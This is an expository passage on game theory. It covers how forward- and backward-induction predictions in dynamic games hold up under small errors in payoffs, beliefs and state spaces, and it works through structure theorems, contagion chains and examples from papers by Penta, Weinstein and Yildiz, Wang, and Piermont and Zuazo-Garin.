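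The difference is that backward rationalizability imposes the condition on beliefs about opponents after *every* history, so there is no set Rⱼ that could grow in the limit. At each history, every μₘ gives probability 1 to continuations that survived the previous round. Limits of such continuations survive in the benchmark by the assumption about earlier rounds, so μ also satisfies the benchmark's condition.

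Neither theorem gives the size of a tolerable error, but we can work it out for backward induction in the three-move game. With x = 2, the prediction depends on three preferences. Player 1 prefers D2 to A2 by 1, player 2, against D2, prefers stopping to advancing by 1, and player 1 prefers stopping to (A1, d) by 2. If every payoff in the first three levels of each player's list is off by less than 0.5, none of these preferences changes, and D1 is the only backward-induction outcome whatever the players initially believe.

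Proposition 3 requires the state spaces to be close, and a state can be far from the original ones even if nobody expects it. Start from common knowledge of x = 2 and add one state in which player 1's payoff from A2 is 3 instead of 1. Player 1 knows which state holds, while player 2 is initially certain that it is the original one. If she then sees A1, under backward induction she can conclude that the new state holds, expect A2 and advance. A player 1 with the original payoffs can therefore be certain that she will reply a, in which case advancing and stopping give player 1 the same payoff. The outcomes (A1, d) and (A1, a, D2) become possible under backward induction. They also become possible under forward induction, because player 2 can now explain A1 in two ways.

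The new state changed no one's beliefs about payoffs at the start of the game, but it lies at a distance of 2 from the original one. An analyst who leaves it out has made a large error by the theorem's measure, even if the state is extremely unlikely. So backward induction is robust to slightly wrong payoffs, including slightly wrong views about what others consider possible, but not to the omission of a remote possibility that a surprised player might turn to.

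### Wang's result for a shared state space

Wang (2026) also concludes that strong rationalizability is robust, which at first seems to conflict with the leading example. The paper starts from weak rationalizability, a more permissive rule. Players must choose sequential best responses, and at the start of the game they must believe that the others are rational, that the others believe the same, and so on. After a surprise, however, they may believe anything that the commonly known information allows.

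In the three-move game with x = 2, player 2 may initially be certain of D1 and, if she sees A1, expect A2. The reply a therefore survives, and so does player 1's plan "A1, then D2", as a tie. This rule already allows all three outcomes that forward induction allows after the small disagreement:

| Model | Weak rationalizability | Strong rationalizability | Backward rationalizability |
|---|---|---|---|
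| x = 2 is common knowledge | D1; (A1, d); (A1, a, D2) | D1 | D1 |
| 1.9 and 2.1 are known to be possible; player 2 starts out certain of 2.1; x is 1.9 | D1; (A1, d); (A1, a, D2) | D1 | D1 |
| Player 2 considers only 2.1; player 1 knows this; x is 1.9 | D1; (A1, d); (A1, a, D2) | D1; (A1, d); (A1, a, D2) | D1 |

In the last row, forward induction excludes nothing that weak rationalizability allows, because player 2 can't explain A1.

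Penta showed in 2010 that weak rationalizability is robust to errors in initial beliefs. Wang asks whether an analyst can narrow its predictions without losing this robustness. A robust refinement is a narrower prediction that agrees, for the types in the analyst's model, with some rule that is robust across all belief hierarchies. To test whether a prediction qualifies, the analyst can check that, for each type in the model, it includes at least one weakly rationalizable strategy of every sufficiently close type. Strong rationalizability passes this test in every model with finitely many types (Wang, Proposition 7).

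Wang defines strong rationalizability in two steps. The first step ignores initial beliefs and finds, for each payoff type, the strategies that survive forward induction under some belief. These strategies determine what a surprised player may believe. The second step adds the initial beliefs of the model's types and eliminates more strategies, using the same procedure as weak rationalizability but starting from the smaller sets left by the first step.

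The proof also relies on this separation. For a type whose initial beliefs differ slightly from those of a type in the model, one can construct a conjecture that fits its initial beliefs and uses the most rational explanation available after every surprise. Some best response to that conjecture is weakly rationalizable for the nearby type and, as the difference in beliefs shrinks to zero, strongly rationalizable for the original type. The two sets of strategies therefore overlap, as the test requires. The construction works because the available explanations come from the first step, which small changes in initial beliefs don't affect. The fixed sets Rⱼ serve the same purpose in the proof of Proposition 2.

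In the two-state game, whatever player 2 initially believes, weak rationalizability allows her both replies and strong rationalizability allows only d. Neither prediction depends on her initial beliefs, so small changes in those beliefs can't change either one.

Wang's theorem does not cover the leading example, because all the nearby models in the theorem share one commonly known information structure. The leading example removes 1.9 from player 2's state space, so no change in her beliefs can restore it. Wang reports that the 2026 revision by Piermont and Zuazo-Garin contains a closely related result, that strong rationalizability is robust across the revision's largest type space.

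The two papers also test different things. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin test whether strong rationalizability, applied separately to each nearby model, ever allows something that it excludes in the benchmark. Wang tests only whether the benchmark prediction agrees with at least one robust rule. If we extended Wang's test to small errors in the state space, the prediction of D1 and d at x = 2 would pass, because backward rationalizability is robust to such errors and makes the same prediction. An analyst could therefore defend D1 at x = 2 against small disagreements, but only by backward induction.

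Wang warns that adding states to a model as a precaution may change the rationalizable choices of its types in a dynamic game, even if the added states have probability zero and we use weak rationalizability. In a game where everyone moves once and at the same time, such states leave those choices unchanged. In a dynamic game, suppose player 2 loses 1 by advancing in every state she considers possible, whatever player 1 does next. She then replies d. If we add a state in which she gains 1 by advancing, she may come to believe in that state after an unexpected A1 and reply a.

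When player 2 considers more payoffs possible, forward induction can allow her fewer replies or more. If she considers only x = 2.1, she may reply a or d. Adding x = 1.9 leaves only d. If the state in which A2 gives player 1 a payoff of 3 is also added, she may again reply a.

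## What happens when almost any payoffs are possible

Adding a single payoff state to the three-move game can let a surprised player 2 advance. Game theorists call a state space rich if it has enough states that each strategy of each player is the best choice in at least one of them, whatever the opponents do. A surprised player can then find a sensible reason for any move and expect almost anything to follow. When the state space is rich, forward and backward induction therefore exclude nothing that weak rationalizability allows, and no sharper prediction is robust even to small errors in initial beliefs.

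### Weak rationalizability and its static counterpart

Penta (2009), in *Higher Order Beliefs in Dynamic Environments*, introduced weak rationalizability under the name interim sequential rationalizability. Let W₀(t) contain all strategies of type t. For k = 1, 2, …, a strategy s belongs to Wₖ(t) if there is a conjecture μ that agrees with t's initial beliefs and satisfies two conditions:

- s is a sequential best response to μ;
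- at the start of the game, μ gives probability 1 to pairs (t′, s′) in which s′ belongs to Wₖ₋₁(t′).

Unlike strong and backward rationalizability, the rule doesn't restrict what a player may believe about her opponents after a surprise. So if everyone knows that x = 1.9 in the three-move game, the rule allows D1, (A1, d) and (A1, a, D2), as it does at x = 2. Forward and backward induction both predict D1 when x = 1.9.

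When all players move once and simultaneously, nobody can be surprised before choosing, so weak rationalizability reduces to interim correlated rationalizability, which Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris introduced in 2007. In each round, a type keeps an action only if it is a best reply to some belief that is consistent with the type's view of the payoffs and the other players' types, and that gives positive probability only to actions those types have kept so far.

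The word "correlated" means that a player may expect an opponent's action to vary with the payoff state even if the opponent has no information about the state. If we forbid such beliefs, predictions can depend on how the analyst writes down the model. Penta repeats an example by Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris in which it is common knowledge that both players consider two states equally likely. The analyst can represent each player by one type, or by two types with identical belief hierarchies. Without correlation, player 1 has one rationalizable action in the one-type model and two in the two-type model, although her beliefs about payoffs are the same in both.

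Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris proved that two types have the same rationalizable actions in every game exactly when they have the same belief hierarchy, and that the actions that survive round m of elimination depend only on the first m orders of beliefs (summarized in Gossner and Veiel, 2026, *Strategic Type Spaces*). Two types that agree on the first hundred orders therefore keep the same actions for a hundred rounds, but may differ after that.

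### How contagion selects a single action

In *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (2007), Weinstein and Yildiz showed how much the later rounds can matter. In one of their examples, two players decide at the same time whether to attack. The table gives a player's own payoff.

| | The other attacks | The other does not attack |
|---|---|---|
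| **Attack** | θ | θ − 1 |
| **Do not attack** | 0 | 0 |

If everyone knows that θ = 0.4, attacking is a best reply when the other player attacks with probability at least 0.6. Both actions are rationalizable, since each is the best reply to itself. Now suppose that θ could also be 1.2 or −0.4. Attacking is dominant at 1.2, where it pays at least 0.2, and not attacking is dominant at −0.4. We can use the first of these values to build a chain of players:

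1. Ann is certain that θ = 1.2, so she attacks.
2. Bob is certain that θ = 0.4 and that he faces Ann. He expects her to attack, so attacking is his only best reply.
3. Carol is certain that θ = 0.4 and that she faces Bob, so she attacks too.
4. Dan is certain that θ = 0.4 and that he faces Carol, and so on.

Bob's first-order belief is the same as under common knowledge of θ = 0.4, but his second-order belief is different, because he thinks Ann believes that θ = 1.2. Carol's beliefs match common knowledge up to the second order, and Dan's up to the third. The hundred-and-first player's beliefs match up to order one hundred, yet attacking is still the only rationalizable action. If Ann is instead certain that θ = −0.4, nobody in the chain attacks. Two sequences of types therefore approach common knowledge of θ = 0.4, but attacking is the only rationalizable action in one, and not attacking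 is the only rationalizable action in the other. A prediction is uniquely selected if, as here, it is the only prediction in each of a series of ever closer models.

Economists call the argument contagion, because behaviour that is dominant in a remote state spreads along the chain. The general proof repeats one step. Suppose an action a is the only best reply to some belief about the payoff state θ and the opponent's action. For each action b of the opponent, we already have a type t_b whose only rationalizable action is b. We create a new type who gives (θ, t_b) the same probability that the old belief gave (θ, b). Since each t_b must choose b, the new type must hold the old belief about both θ and the opponent's action, so her only rationalizable action is a. If a is only tied for best, we first add a little probability to the state in which a is dominant.

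Weinstein and Yildiz proved that, under richness, every rationalizable action of every type in a finite model is the only rationalizable action for some types arbitrarily close to that type, so no refinement of rationalizability is robust. Suppose a rule excludes the rationalizable action a for type t. There are types tₘ approaching t for whom a is the only rationalizable action, so any rule that predicts something rationalizable must predict a for them. A robust rule would therefore have to allow a for t.

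They also proved that types with a single rationalizable action are generic, meaning that every type has such types arbitrarily close to it, and that a small enough change in the beliefs of any such type leaves it with the same single rationalizable action. An analyst who measures finitely many orders of beliefs with a little error can therefore never rule out a unique prediction from better measurements, but she can't tell beforehand which prediction it would be. The result does not imply that most real players have beliefs that leave them only one rationalizable action.

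The result doesn't depend on everyone in the chain being mistaken about the next person. In a version of the email game, θ is 1.2 or 0.4 with equal probability, player 1 learns which, and the players exchange automatic messages if θ is 0.4. Each message gets lost with probability one half. Anyone waiting for a reply assigns probability 2/3 to her last message having been lost. If player 2 receives no message, she attacks, because θ is probably 1.2. Anyone waiting for a reply then assigns probability at least 2/3 to facing someone who attacks, more than the 0.6 she needs to attack, so she attacks too. If we replace 1.2 with −0.4, the same reasoning leads everyone not to attack.

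These models differ from common knowledge of θ = 0.4 in another respect, since the players start from a probability of only one half that θ = 0.4. Kajii and Morris (1997) count a model as close only if the original payoffs are very likely before anyone receives information. Nearby models can then select only not attacking, because that is the better choice for someone who thinks the other player is equally likely to attack or not. Weinstein and Yildiz accept that this standard suits cases where the analyst knows how the players got their information. Their own standard is for players who simply have beliefs, without an earlier stage. How fragile the predictions are therefore depends on what the analyst knows about where the beliefs came from.

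### Richness in games with several moves

The proof starts from types with a strictly dominant action, but in a game tree there may be none. In the three-move game, player 2 gets the same payoff from planning a or d if player 1 stops at once, so no payoffs at the four outcomes can make either plan strictly dominant. Weinstein and Yildiz suggested adding small accidents that sometimes replace a player's intended move with another. Every history then has positive probability, so players never see a move they had ruled out, which removes much of what makes dynamic games distinctive. They hoped for an extension without such accidents.

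*A structure theorem for rationalizability in the normal form of dynamic games* (Chen, 2012) treats each complete plan as a single action. Its theorem assumes that players have no relevant knowledge of the payoffs and that the possible payoffs at the end of the game are sufficiently varied. Uniqueness here means that all of a player's remaining plans lead to the same outcome against any given plans of the opponents. Chen concluded that, without restrictions on what players know about payoffs, the order of moves does not make refinements more robust.

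Penta (2012), in *Higher Order Uncertainty and Information*, also lets players have private information about payoffs, and uses weak rationalizability. In Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's restatement of Penta's condition, a state space is rich if, for every payoff type of a player and every strategy, she has another payoff type that makes the strategy conditionally dominant and leaves her opponents' payoffs unchanged. A strategy is conditionally dominant if, at every history it can reach, following it gives a higher payoff than making a different move there, whatever the opponents do.

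Chen's approach requires only that a plan be best under a player's initial belief, while Penta's also requires good choices after surprises. This makes no difference if a player knows nothing about her own payoffs, because after a surprise she can come to believe in payoffs that justify whatever she planned. It does matter if she knows her payoffs. For example, suppose a reply would cost her money whatever followed, but she is certain that she won't get to move. She can plan that reply under Chen's approach but not under Penta's.

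The three-move game with x = 1.9 shows how contagion works over several moves. Add two states that change only player 1's payoffs, and let player 1 know which state holds:

| Payoff state | D1 | A1, d | A1, a, D2 | A1, a, A2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| D2 state | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A2 state | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the D2 state, "A1, then D2" is conditionally dominant, and in the A2 state, "A1, then A2" is. Let ε be a small positive probability, and consider four players:

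1. Rosa, as player 2, gives the D2 state probability ε and the original state the rest. In both states, a player 1 who advances plans to finish with D2. Rosa gave A1 positive probability, so she must use conditional probability after seeing it. She expects D2 and replies d.
2. Sam, as player 1, has the original payoffs and is certain of facing Rosa. He expects d, so he stops.
3. Tara, as player 2, gives probability 1 − ε to facing Sam and ε to the A2 state. Sam never advances, so A1 convinces her that the A2 state holds. She expects A2 and replies a.
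4. Uri, as player 1, has the original payoffs and is certain of facing Tara. He expects a, so he advances and plans D2, which gives him 2 instead of 1.9.

When Uri meets Tara, the only weakly rationalizable outcome is (A1, a, D2). As ε shrinks to zero, their beliefs approach common belief in the original payoffs. If the two extra states were impossible, forward and backward induction would predict D1 under that common belief. Penta has a similar example, in which beliefs close to the benchmark select an outcome that forward induction had excluded.

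In the email game, the payoffs were never close to common knowledge in the sense of common p-belief. Here, even that stricter kind of closeness doesn't prevent the selection. If Rosa thinks that a player 1 with the original payoffs would be Sam, the original payoffs are common p-belief with p = 1 − ε. The selection still works because Tara initially gives the A2 state a probability of only ε, but gives it probability 1 after A1.

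### Why the three rules coincide

Suppose it is common knowledge that all three states are possible, and that everyone initially believes the original one holds. If player 2 sees A1, both forward and backward induction allow her to attribute it to the A2 state and reply a, or to the D2 state and reply d. Player 1 can therefore stop or advance under either rule, and both rules allow the same three outcomes as weak rationalizability.

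Earlier results imply that, under richness, this happens in every game. Let R stand for either strong or backward rationalizability, and treat two plans as the same if they differ only at histories they prevent. Take any type t in a finite model and any strategy s in W(t).

- By the structure theorem, there are types tₘ approaching t with W(tₘ) = {s}.
- R always allows at least one strategy and never allows one that W excludes, so R(tₘ) = {s}.
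- R is robust to small errors in initial beliefs, so s belongs to R(t).

Hence R(t) = W(t). Piermont and Zuazo-Garin derive both equalities from their robustness theorems in this way. In 2007, Battigalli and Siniscalchi obtained a similar result for forward induction when players initially have common belief in one payoff state. Wang shows that strong and weak rationalizability coincide whenever the structure theorem holds, even if the state space is not fully rich.

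Under richness, forward induction makes the same predictions as weak rationalizability. Its robustness to errors in initial beliefs is therefore consistent with the structure theorem, which implies that no rule sharper than weak rationalizability can be robust to such errors.

### Is richness a reasonable assumption?

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin object that richness makes dynamic modelling largely redundant. Economists usually model moves over time because players learn from what others do, but under richness a surprising move never rules out any plan consistent with it. They also point out that richness is a demanding assumption about common knowledge. Everyone has to know that, for any strategy, the others could come to believe in payoffs that make it dominant. Adding states commits the analyst to what players would consider after a surprise, even though it looks like a way to assume less.

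Penta, who proved one of the structure theorems, expresses similar reservations in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty* (2013). He observes that richness essentially drops every common-knowledge assumption about payoffs, which in many settings is a needlessly demanding test. If the outcomes of the three-move game are sums of money, for example, an analyst may be confident that player 1 prefers more to less, and then has no reason to include a state in which player 1 prefers the smaller sum at her last move.

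The argument for assuming richness is that analysts rarely have good evidence that anything about payoffs is common knowledge. Richness is also useful as a check for analysts who do make common-knowledge assumptions. Weinstein and Yildiz recommend looking at all rationalizable strategies to see which predictions would survive without those assumptions. For instance, if every weakly rationalizable strategy in a rich model leads to a sale, analysts can predict a sale without using forward or backward induction.

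A refinement can fail even when players know something about the payoffs. *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability in Infinite-Horizon Games* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2009) extends Chen's result to games without a fixed end, including repeated games and bargaining. In a repeated game, take any feasible payoffs that give every player more than she can secure on her own. If the players are patient enough, some beliefs close to the benchmark make payoffs arbitrarily close to these the only rationalizable ones. This holds even if everyone knows that each player adds up her payoffs across rounds and knows how much less she counts later rounds, as long as the payoffs within a round are uncertain.

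### A coordination game with an outside option

Wang drops the richness assumption and asks what follows from any given set of possible payoffs. In one example, player 1 can stay out (O), which gives each player a payoff of 2. Otherwise she enters and chooses L or R, and player 2 then chooses ℓ or r without seeing which she chose. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

| | ℓ | r |
|---|---|---|
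| **Enter, L** | 3, 3 | ω, 0 |
| **Enter, R** | −ω, 0 | 3, 3 |

Player 1 knows ω, and the analyst assumes throughout that the players initially have common belief in ω = 0. Every strategy is then weakly rationalizable. Entering with L is best if player 1 expects ℓ, and entering with R is best if she expects r. If she thinks the two equally likely, either way of entering gives her 1.5 on average, so she stays out. Player 2 can justify either reply by expecting the matching move. Forward and backward induction don't narrow the outcomes either, because both ways of entering can be sensible.

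Suppose first that ω = 0 is the only possible value. Each player then has only one possible belief hierarchy. No nearby hierarchies exist that could single out one strategy or make a prediction fail, so any choice among the rationalizable strategies counts as robust.

Now suppose ω could also be 4. In that state, entering with L gives player 1 a payoff of 3 or 4, more than any alternative against either reply. A player 2 who is certain that ω = 4 therefore replies ℓ. A player 1 who knows that ω = 0 but is certain of facing this player 2 enters with L. A player 2 who is certain that ω = 0 and that she faces this player 1 also replies ℓ. Each further step in the chain moves the belief in ω = 4 to a higher order, and L and ℓ remain the only choices.

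No other strategy can be selected in this case. L is the best way to play against ℓ for both values of ω, and ℓ is the best reply to L. The players can therefore expect each other to play this way whatever they believe about ω, so L and ℓ are rationalizable for every type and no other strategy can be a type's only rationalizable choice. For the same reason, an analyst who predicts entry with L and the reply ℓ never picks something that a nearby model excludes. Doubt about what is common knowledge narrows the prediction here, which neither forward nor backward induction could do.

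The narrowing depends heavily on which value we add. By symmetry, adding −4 instead of 4 selects R and r. If both values are possible, each of the four choices L, R, ℓ and r can be selected, and so can staying out (O). O is player 1's only choice if she knows that ω = 0 and thinks she is equally likely to face someone who can only reply ℓ or someone who can only reply r, because O pays 2 and entering pays an expected 1.5.

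| Possible values of ω | Player 1's strategies that can be uniquely selected | Player 2's | Sharpest robust prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | Any one strategy for each player |
| 0 and 4 | Enter with L | ℓ | Enter with L; ℓ |
| 0, 4 and −4 | All three | ℓ and r | All strategies |

An analyst who wants to use the sharp prediction in the middle row therefore needs a reason to think that players would consider ω = 4 but not ω = −4. The players' initial beliefs can't be that reason, because they are the same in every row.

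### When can every prediction be selected?

When both 4 and −4 are possible, every rationalizable strategy can be selected. Yet the state space is not rich in Penta's sense, because staying out isn't dominant for any of the three values. So richness isn't necessary for a structure theorem, though it is sufficient. Wang found the exact condition.

The structure theorem holds exactly when, for every payoff type of every player, each strategy that is weakly rationalizable under some belief hierarchy is also the only weakly rationalizable strategy under some, possibly different, hierarchy. This condition is clearly necessary, because a strategy that is never the only weakly rationalizable one can't be the only one under a hierarchy near the analyst's model. Surprisingly, the condition is also sufficient. The hierarchy under which a strategy is unique may be very far from the analyst's model,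 but contagion can make the strategy unique near the model too, by moving the remote beliefs to higher orders or giving them a tiny probability.

Whether uniqueness is generic, in Weinstein and Yildiz's sense, depends on a weaker condition, that every belief hierarchy allows at least one strategy on the second list for the player's payoff type. With ω = 0 or 4, the structure theorem fails because r is rationalizable but never the only reply. The weaker condition still holds, because every player 2 may reply ℓ and every player 1 may enter with L. In such cases, the analyst can find the sharpest robust prediction by running the weak-rationalizability procedure with only the strategies on the second list.

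We can check these conditions without going through infinitely many hierarchies. We start with the strategies that are dominant for some payoff type, add those that are the only best reply to them, and continue until nothing new appears. In the coordination game with ω = 0 or 4, this adds ℓ in the second round and L at ω = 0 in the third, and then stops.

### Why adding states is riskier in dynamic games

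In a one-move game, an analyst can find the rationalizable actions in a small model and then ask what richness implies, because the added states only give her more nearby hierarchies to consider. In a dynamic game, a surprise can lead players to believe in the added states, so adding them may change the prediction whose robustness we want to test. Wang therefore warns against reading the dynamic structure theorem like the static one.

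The weakly rationalizable strategies were the same in all three versions of the coordination game because both players know their own payoffs. Penta proved that, under this condition, adding states never changes the weakly rationalizable strategies of the original types. New states can give a surprised player new explanations for her opponent's move, but under weak rationalizability she could already expect any behaviour after a surprise. Her own payoffs don't change, so no new reply becomes sensible. But if she isn't sure of her own payoffs, she may come to believe she is in a state where a previously foolish reply is worthwhile.

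Forward and backward induction lack this protection, because they limit a surprised player's expectations to behaviour that makes sense for some possible payoffs. That is why the A2 state let player 2 reply a under both rules, although she knows her own payoffs.

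## Selecting a single outcome by changing higher-order views

Under richness, forward induction excludes nothing that weak rationalizability allows. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin found a way to use the extreme payoff states that drive contagion without weakening forward induction in this way. They leave each player's own state space almost unchanged and add the extreme states only at higher levels of her list, in what she thinks others think is possible. For any outcome that forward induction allows, there are then nearby models in which it allows only that outcome.

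### Richness at higher levels

A subjective payoff structure satisfies first-order richness if its first entry, the state space the player herself considers, is rich. It satisfies second-order richness if the structure she attributes to each opponent satisfies first-order richness, and so on for higher orders. It satisfies higher-order richness if it meets any of these conditions. A player's structure can therefore satisfy higher-order richness because of what she thinks her opponents think about her, even if she is sure that most strategies are never dominant and that her opponents agree. Penta's structure theorem requires the much stronger condition that a rich state space is common knowledge.

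Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's Proposition 1 states that the structures with higher-order richness form an open and dense set. "Dense" means that every structure has some of them arbitrarily close to it. Keeping the first n levels of a player's list and continuing the list with rich state spaces produces one. As n grows, the new lists agree with the original at more levels, so they converge to it.

The published proof switches to the rich spaces all at once, which generally violates the condition that players agree on what each of them might privately know. Spreading the switch over two levels avoids this. The first adds states only for the payoffs of the player who doesn't hold the view at that level, and the second adds the rest.

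A property is "open" if a small enough change never destroys it. Dominance survives small changes because it rests on strict comparisons. But richness also requires that the payoff type that makes a strategy dominant leave the opponents' payoffs exactly unchanged, and the slightest change can break an exact equality. The claim therefore needs a version of richness that allows small differences.

The proposition also doesn't imply that real players are likely to hold such views. We could also continue every list with a single payoff state, so the lists that end in complete agreement on one state are dense too.

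### A chain of players in a coordination game

An example shows how the extreme states can work from a distance. It is Wang's coordination game with ω = 0 and one more choice for each player. Player 1 can stay out, which gives each player 2. If she enters, both choose at the same time:

| | ℓ | r | n |
|---|---|---|---|
| **L** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **R** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **N** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

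In the benchmark, these payoffs are common knowledge. No sensible player 1 gives up the 2 she gets by staying out to play N, which gives her at most 1. Under forward induction, player 2 therefore expects L or R after entry and never replies n. Player 1 may enter with L, enter with R, or stay out. Staying out is best if she thinks ℓ and r are equally likely. Backward induction also allows the reply n, because player 2 may regard entry as a mistake and expect N to follow.

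As in Wang's version with a single possible state, no change in beliefs alone can select anything, so we add two states. In the L state, player 1 gets 4 from entering with L whatever player 2 does, and in the R state she gets 4 from entering with R. Player 1 knows which state holds. (A fully rich space would contain more states, but these are enough here.) Now consider four players:

1. Vera, as player 2, thinks it is common knowledge that all three states are possible, and she is certain of the L state. She expects L and replies ℓ.
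2. Walt, as player 1, considers only the original state and is certain of facing Vera. He expects ℓ, so he enters with L and gets 3 instead of 2.
3. Xenia, as player 2, considers only the original state and is certain of facing Walt. She replies ℓ.
4. Yves, as player 1, considers only the original state and is certain of facing Xenia. He enters with L.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and above | Only choice |
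|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | All three | All three | All three | All three | ℓ |
| Walt | Original | All three | All three | All three | L |
| Xenia | Original | Original | All three | All three | ℓ |
| Yves | Original | Original | Original | All three | L |

Each new player agrees with the benchmark at one more level than the one before. If we continue the chain far enough, the views of player 1 and player 2 match common knowledge of the original payoffs for a hundred levels, yet forward induction allows only L and ℓ. The new states concern player 1's payoffs and always first appear at a level that describes player 2's view, so neither player is wrong about her own payoff type.

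If Vera is certain of the R state instead, the same lists select R and r. A player 1 who thinks player 2 is equally likely to come from either chain stays out. We can also select a failure to coordinate. When Yves meets a player 2 from the R chain, he plays L, she replies r, and both get 0, although each was certain of getting 3.

Changing higher-order views in this way can't select the reply n. Suppose we add a state in which N gives player 1 a payoff of 4, and Vera is certain of that state and replies n. Walt, who has the original payoffs, then stays out. Xenia expects him to stay out, so entry surprises her, but her own state space contains only the original payoffs, so she can't explain entry by a plan to play N. She expects L or R and doesn't reply n. If her state space included the new state, she could give it a tiny initial probability, believe in it after seeing entry and reply n.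 Forward induction still excludes n here because the first levels of her list don't include the extreme states.

### The general theorem

Theorem 1 of Piermont and Zuazo-Garin covers every finite game with a commonly known state space Υ. Take a type tᵢ for each player, with beliefs from a model that has finitely many types, and any combination s of strongly rationalizable strategies. Then there are models (dⁿ, tⁿ), where dⁿ lists the players' subjective payoff structures, such that

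(dⁿ, tⁿ) → (Υ, t), and every sⁿ in F(dⁿ, tⁿ) leads to the same outcome as s.

The theorem doesn't require Υ to be rich, so it applies to games in which forward induction gives sharper predictions than weak rationalizability. The structure theorems of Penta and Chen concern games in which forward induction can't give sharper predictions.

Before building a chain, the proof has to break ties and ensure that player 2 can still explain unexpected moves. Suppose staying out of the coordination game paid player 1 3 instead of 2. Entering with L would then be optimal only if player 1 were certain of ℓ, and even then it would only tie with staying out, so Walt could stay out. To break such ties, the proof adds payoff types that receive a bonus of 1/n at every outcome a given strategy can reach. With the bonus, Walt gets 3 + 1/n from L and has to enter. The original payoff types remain possible, so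 player 2 can still explain every move she could explain before. The leading example of disagreement about x lacks this safeguard, because x = 2 is no longer in player 2's state space.

A surprised player may have several reasonable replies. For example, if player 2 is certain that player 1 will stay out and player 1 enters, player 2 may expect either L or R. The proof avoids such surprises by moving a small probability, 1/m, from her initial belief to opponents who reach the histories that surviving strategies can reach. If she gives probability 1/m to facing Yves and the rest to facing someone who stays out, she concludes from entry that she faces Yves, and she replies ℓ.

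Once each strategy is strictly best and every relevant history has positive probability, the proof attaches a rich structure beyond level k. Players that far along the chain have dominant strategies. Through the chain, their behaviour determines that of a player whose first k levels and first k orders of beliefs are as required. The attached structure again needs the two-step switch described above, a requirement the coordination example already satisfies.

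### Why the theorem selects outcomes and not strategies

The chain controls what players do only at histories that their opponents' surviving strategies can reach. At other histories, forward induction may not restrict players' beliefs, and no change at higher levels can then restrict them.

In the three-move game with a commonly known x = 2.1, for example, player 1 stops, and player 2 may plan either a or d because she can't explain A1. If the payoffs in the first two levels of player 2's list are off by less than 0.05, stopping still gives player 1 more than she can get by advancing, whatever the higher levels are. Player 2 therefore still can't explain A1, and both replies survive. Forward induction predicts D1 in all these models but doesn't select a reply in any of them.

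The theorem by Battigalli and Catonini about restrictions on initial beliefs likewise concerns outcomes, not strategies.

### Two conclusions that do not carry over

Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem for one-move games let them conclude that types with a unique prediction are typical and that no refinement of rationalizability is robust. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin warn that their own theorem supports neither conclusion.

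The theorem guarantees a nearby model with one outcome when the original model has a commonly known state space, but not near every model. In the leading example, all three outcomes persist throughout a neighbourhood of the model. Arbitrarily close to the benchmark x = 2, there are therefore both models with one outcome and regions where every model has three. In one-move games with a rich state space, no such region exists.

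Piermont and Zuazo-Garin report more favourable results for a later version of the work in a May 2022 seminar abstract. Forward-induction predictions are robust for a generic subset of all hierarchies of state spaces. They are also generically unique within an open set that contains the hierarchies for most commonly known state spaces, including ones that aren't rich. If so, x = 2 must be an exception, since regions with three persistent outcomes lie arbitrarily close to it. "Unique" must also refer to outcomes, because both of player 2's replies persist around x = 2.1. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin still conclude that arbitrarily small disagreements can produce forward-induction outcomes that backward induction excludes.

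The conclusion about refinements fails for a different reason. Weinstein and Yildiz's argument applies to rules that always predict something rationalizable. The corresponding argument for Theorem 1 would need a rule that always predicts something strongly rationalizable, but perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the standard equilibrium concept for dynamic games, can predict something that isn't strongly rationalizable.

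If R and r are removed from the coordination game, player 2 can explain entry only by L, so forward induction predicts that player 1 enters and plays L and that player 2 replies with ℓ. But there is also an equilibrium in which player 1 stays out because the players would choose N and n after entry. Neither player could gain by changing only her own choice after entry, and player 1 prefers the payoff of 2 from staying out to the payoff of 1 from N. A model with a single forward-induction outcome can therefore have an equilibrium with a different outcome, so selecting the forward-induction outcome in nearby models doesn't show that the equilibrium prediction is fragile.

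### An outcome that backward induction can never select

Backward-induction predictions are robust to changes in the state spaces, but they don't always let us select a single outcome. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin show this with an example that has the same moves as the three-move game and two possible payoff states. Each cell gives player 1's payoff first.

| Moves | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
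| D1 | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| A1, d | 3, 3 | 3, 0 |
| A1, a, D2 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| A1, a, A2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

It is common knowledge that both states are possible, that player 1 knows which one holds, and that player 2 doesn't. In state 1, player 1 stops, since advancing gives her at most 3. In state 2, she advances and plans A2, which is best whatever player 2 does. Player 2 wants to reply d in state 1 and a in state 2.

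Suppose player 2 initially gives state 2 a positive probability, however small. Player 1 advances only in state 2, so after A1 player 2 must be certain of state 2. She then expects A2, so advancing gives her 2 and stopping gives her 0, and her only best reply is a.

If she initially gives state 2 probability zero, A1 surprises her. Replies a and d both survive backward induction. She may conclude that the state is 2 and reply a, or she may keep believing in state 1, regard A1 as a mistake and reply d, which pays her 3 in state 1.

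In the benchmark, player 1 initially has common belief in state 2 and player 2 has common belief in state 1, so the outcome (A1, d) is possible under backward induction. Selecting it would require nearby models in which d is player 2's only surviving reply. But if every payoff in the first two levels of her list is within 0.5 of its benchmark value, her state space still consists of states like state 1, in which player 1 stops, and states like state 2, in which player 1 advances and plans A2. Reply a always survives, and d survives with it only if she gives the second group zero probability. Therefore d is never the only prediction, whatever the higher levels contain.

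### What is the sharpest robust prediction?

The usual argument from unique selection fails, so Piermont and Zuazo-Garin leave open whether backward rationalizability is the sharpest rule that is robust to errors in the whole model and, if it isn't, which rule is.

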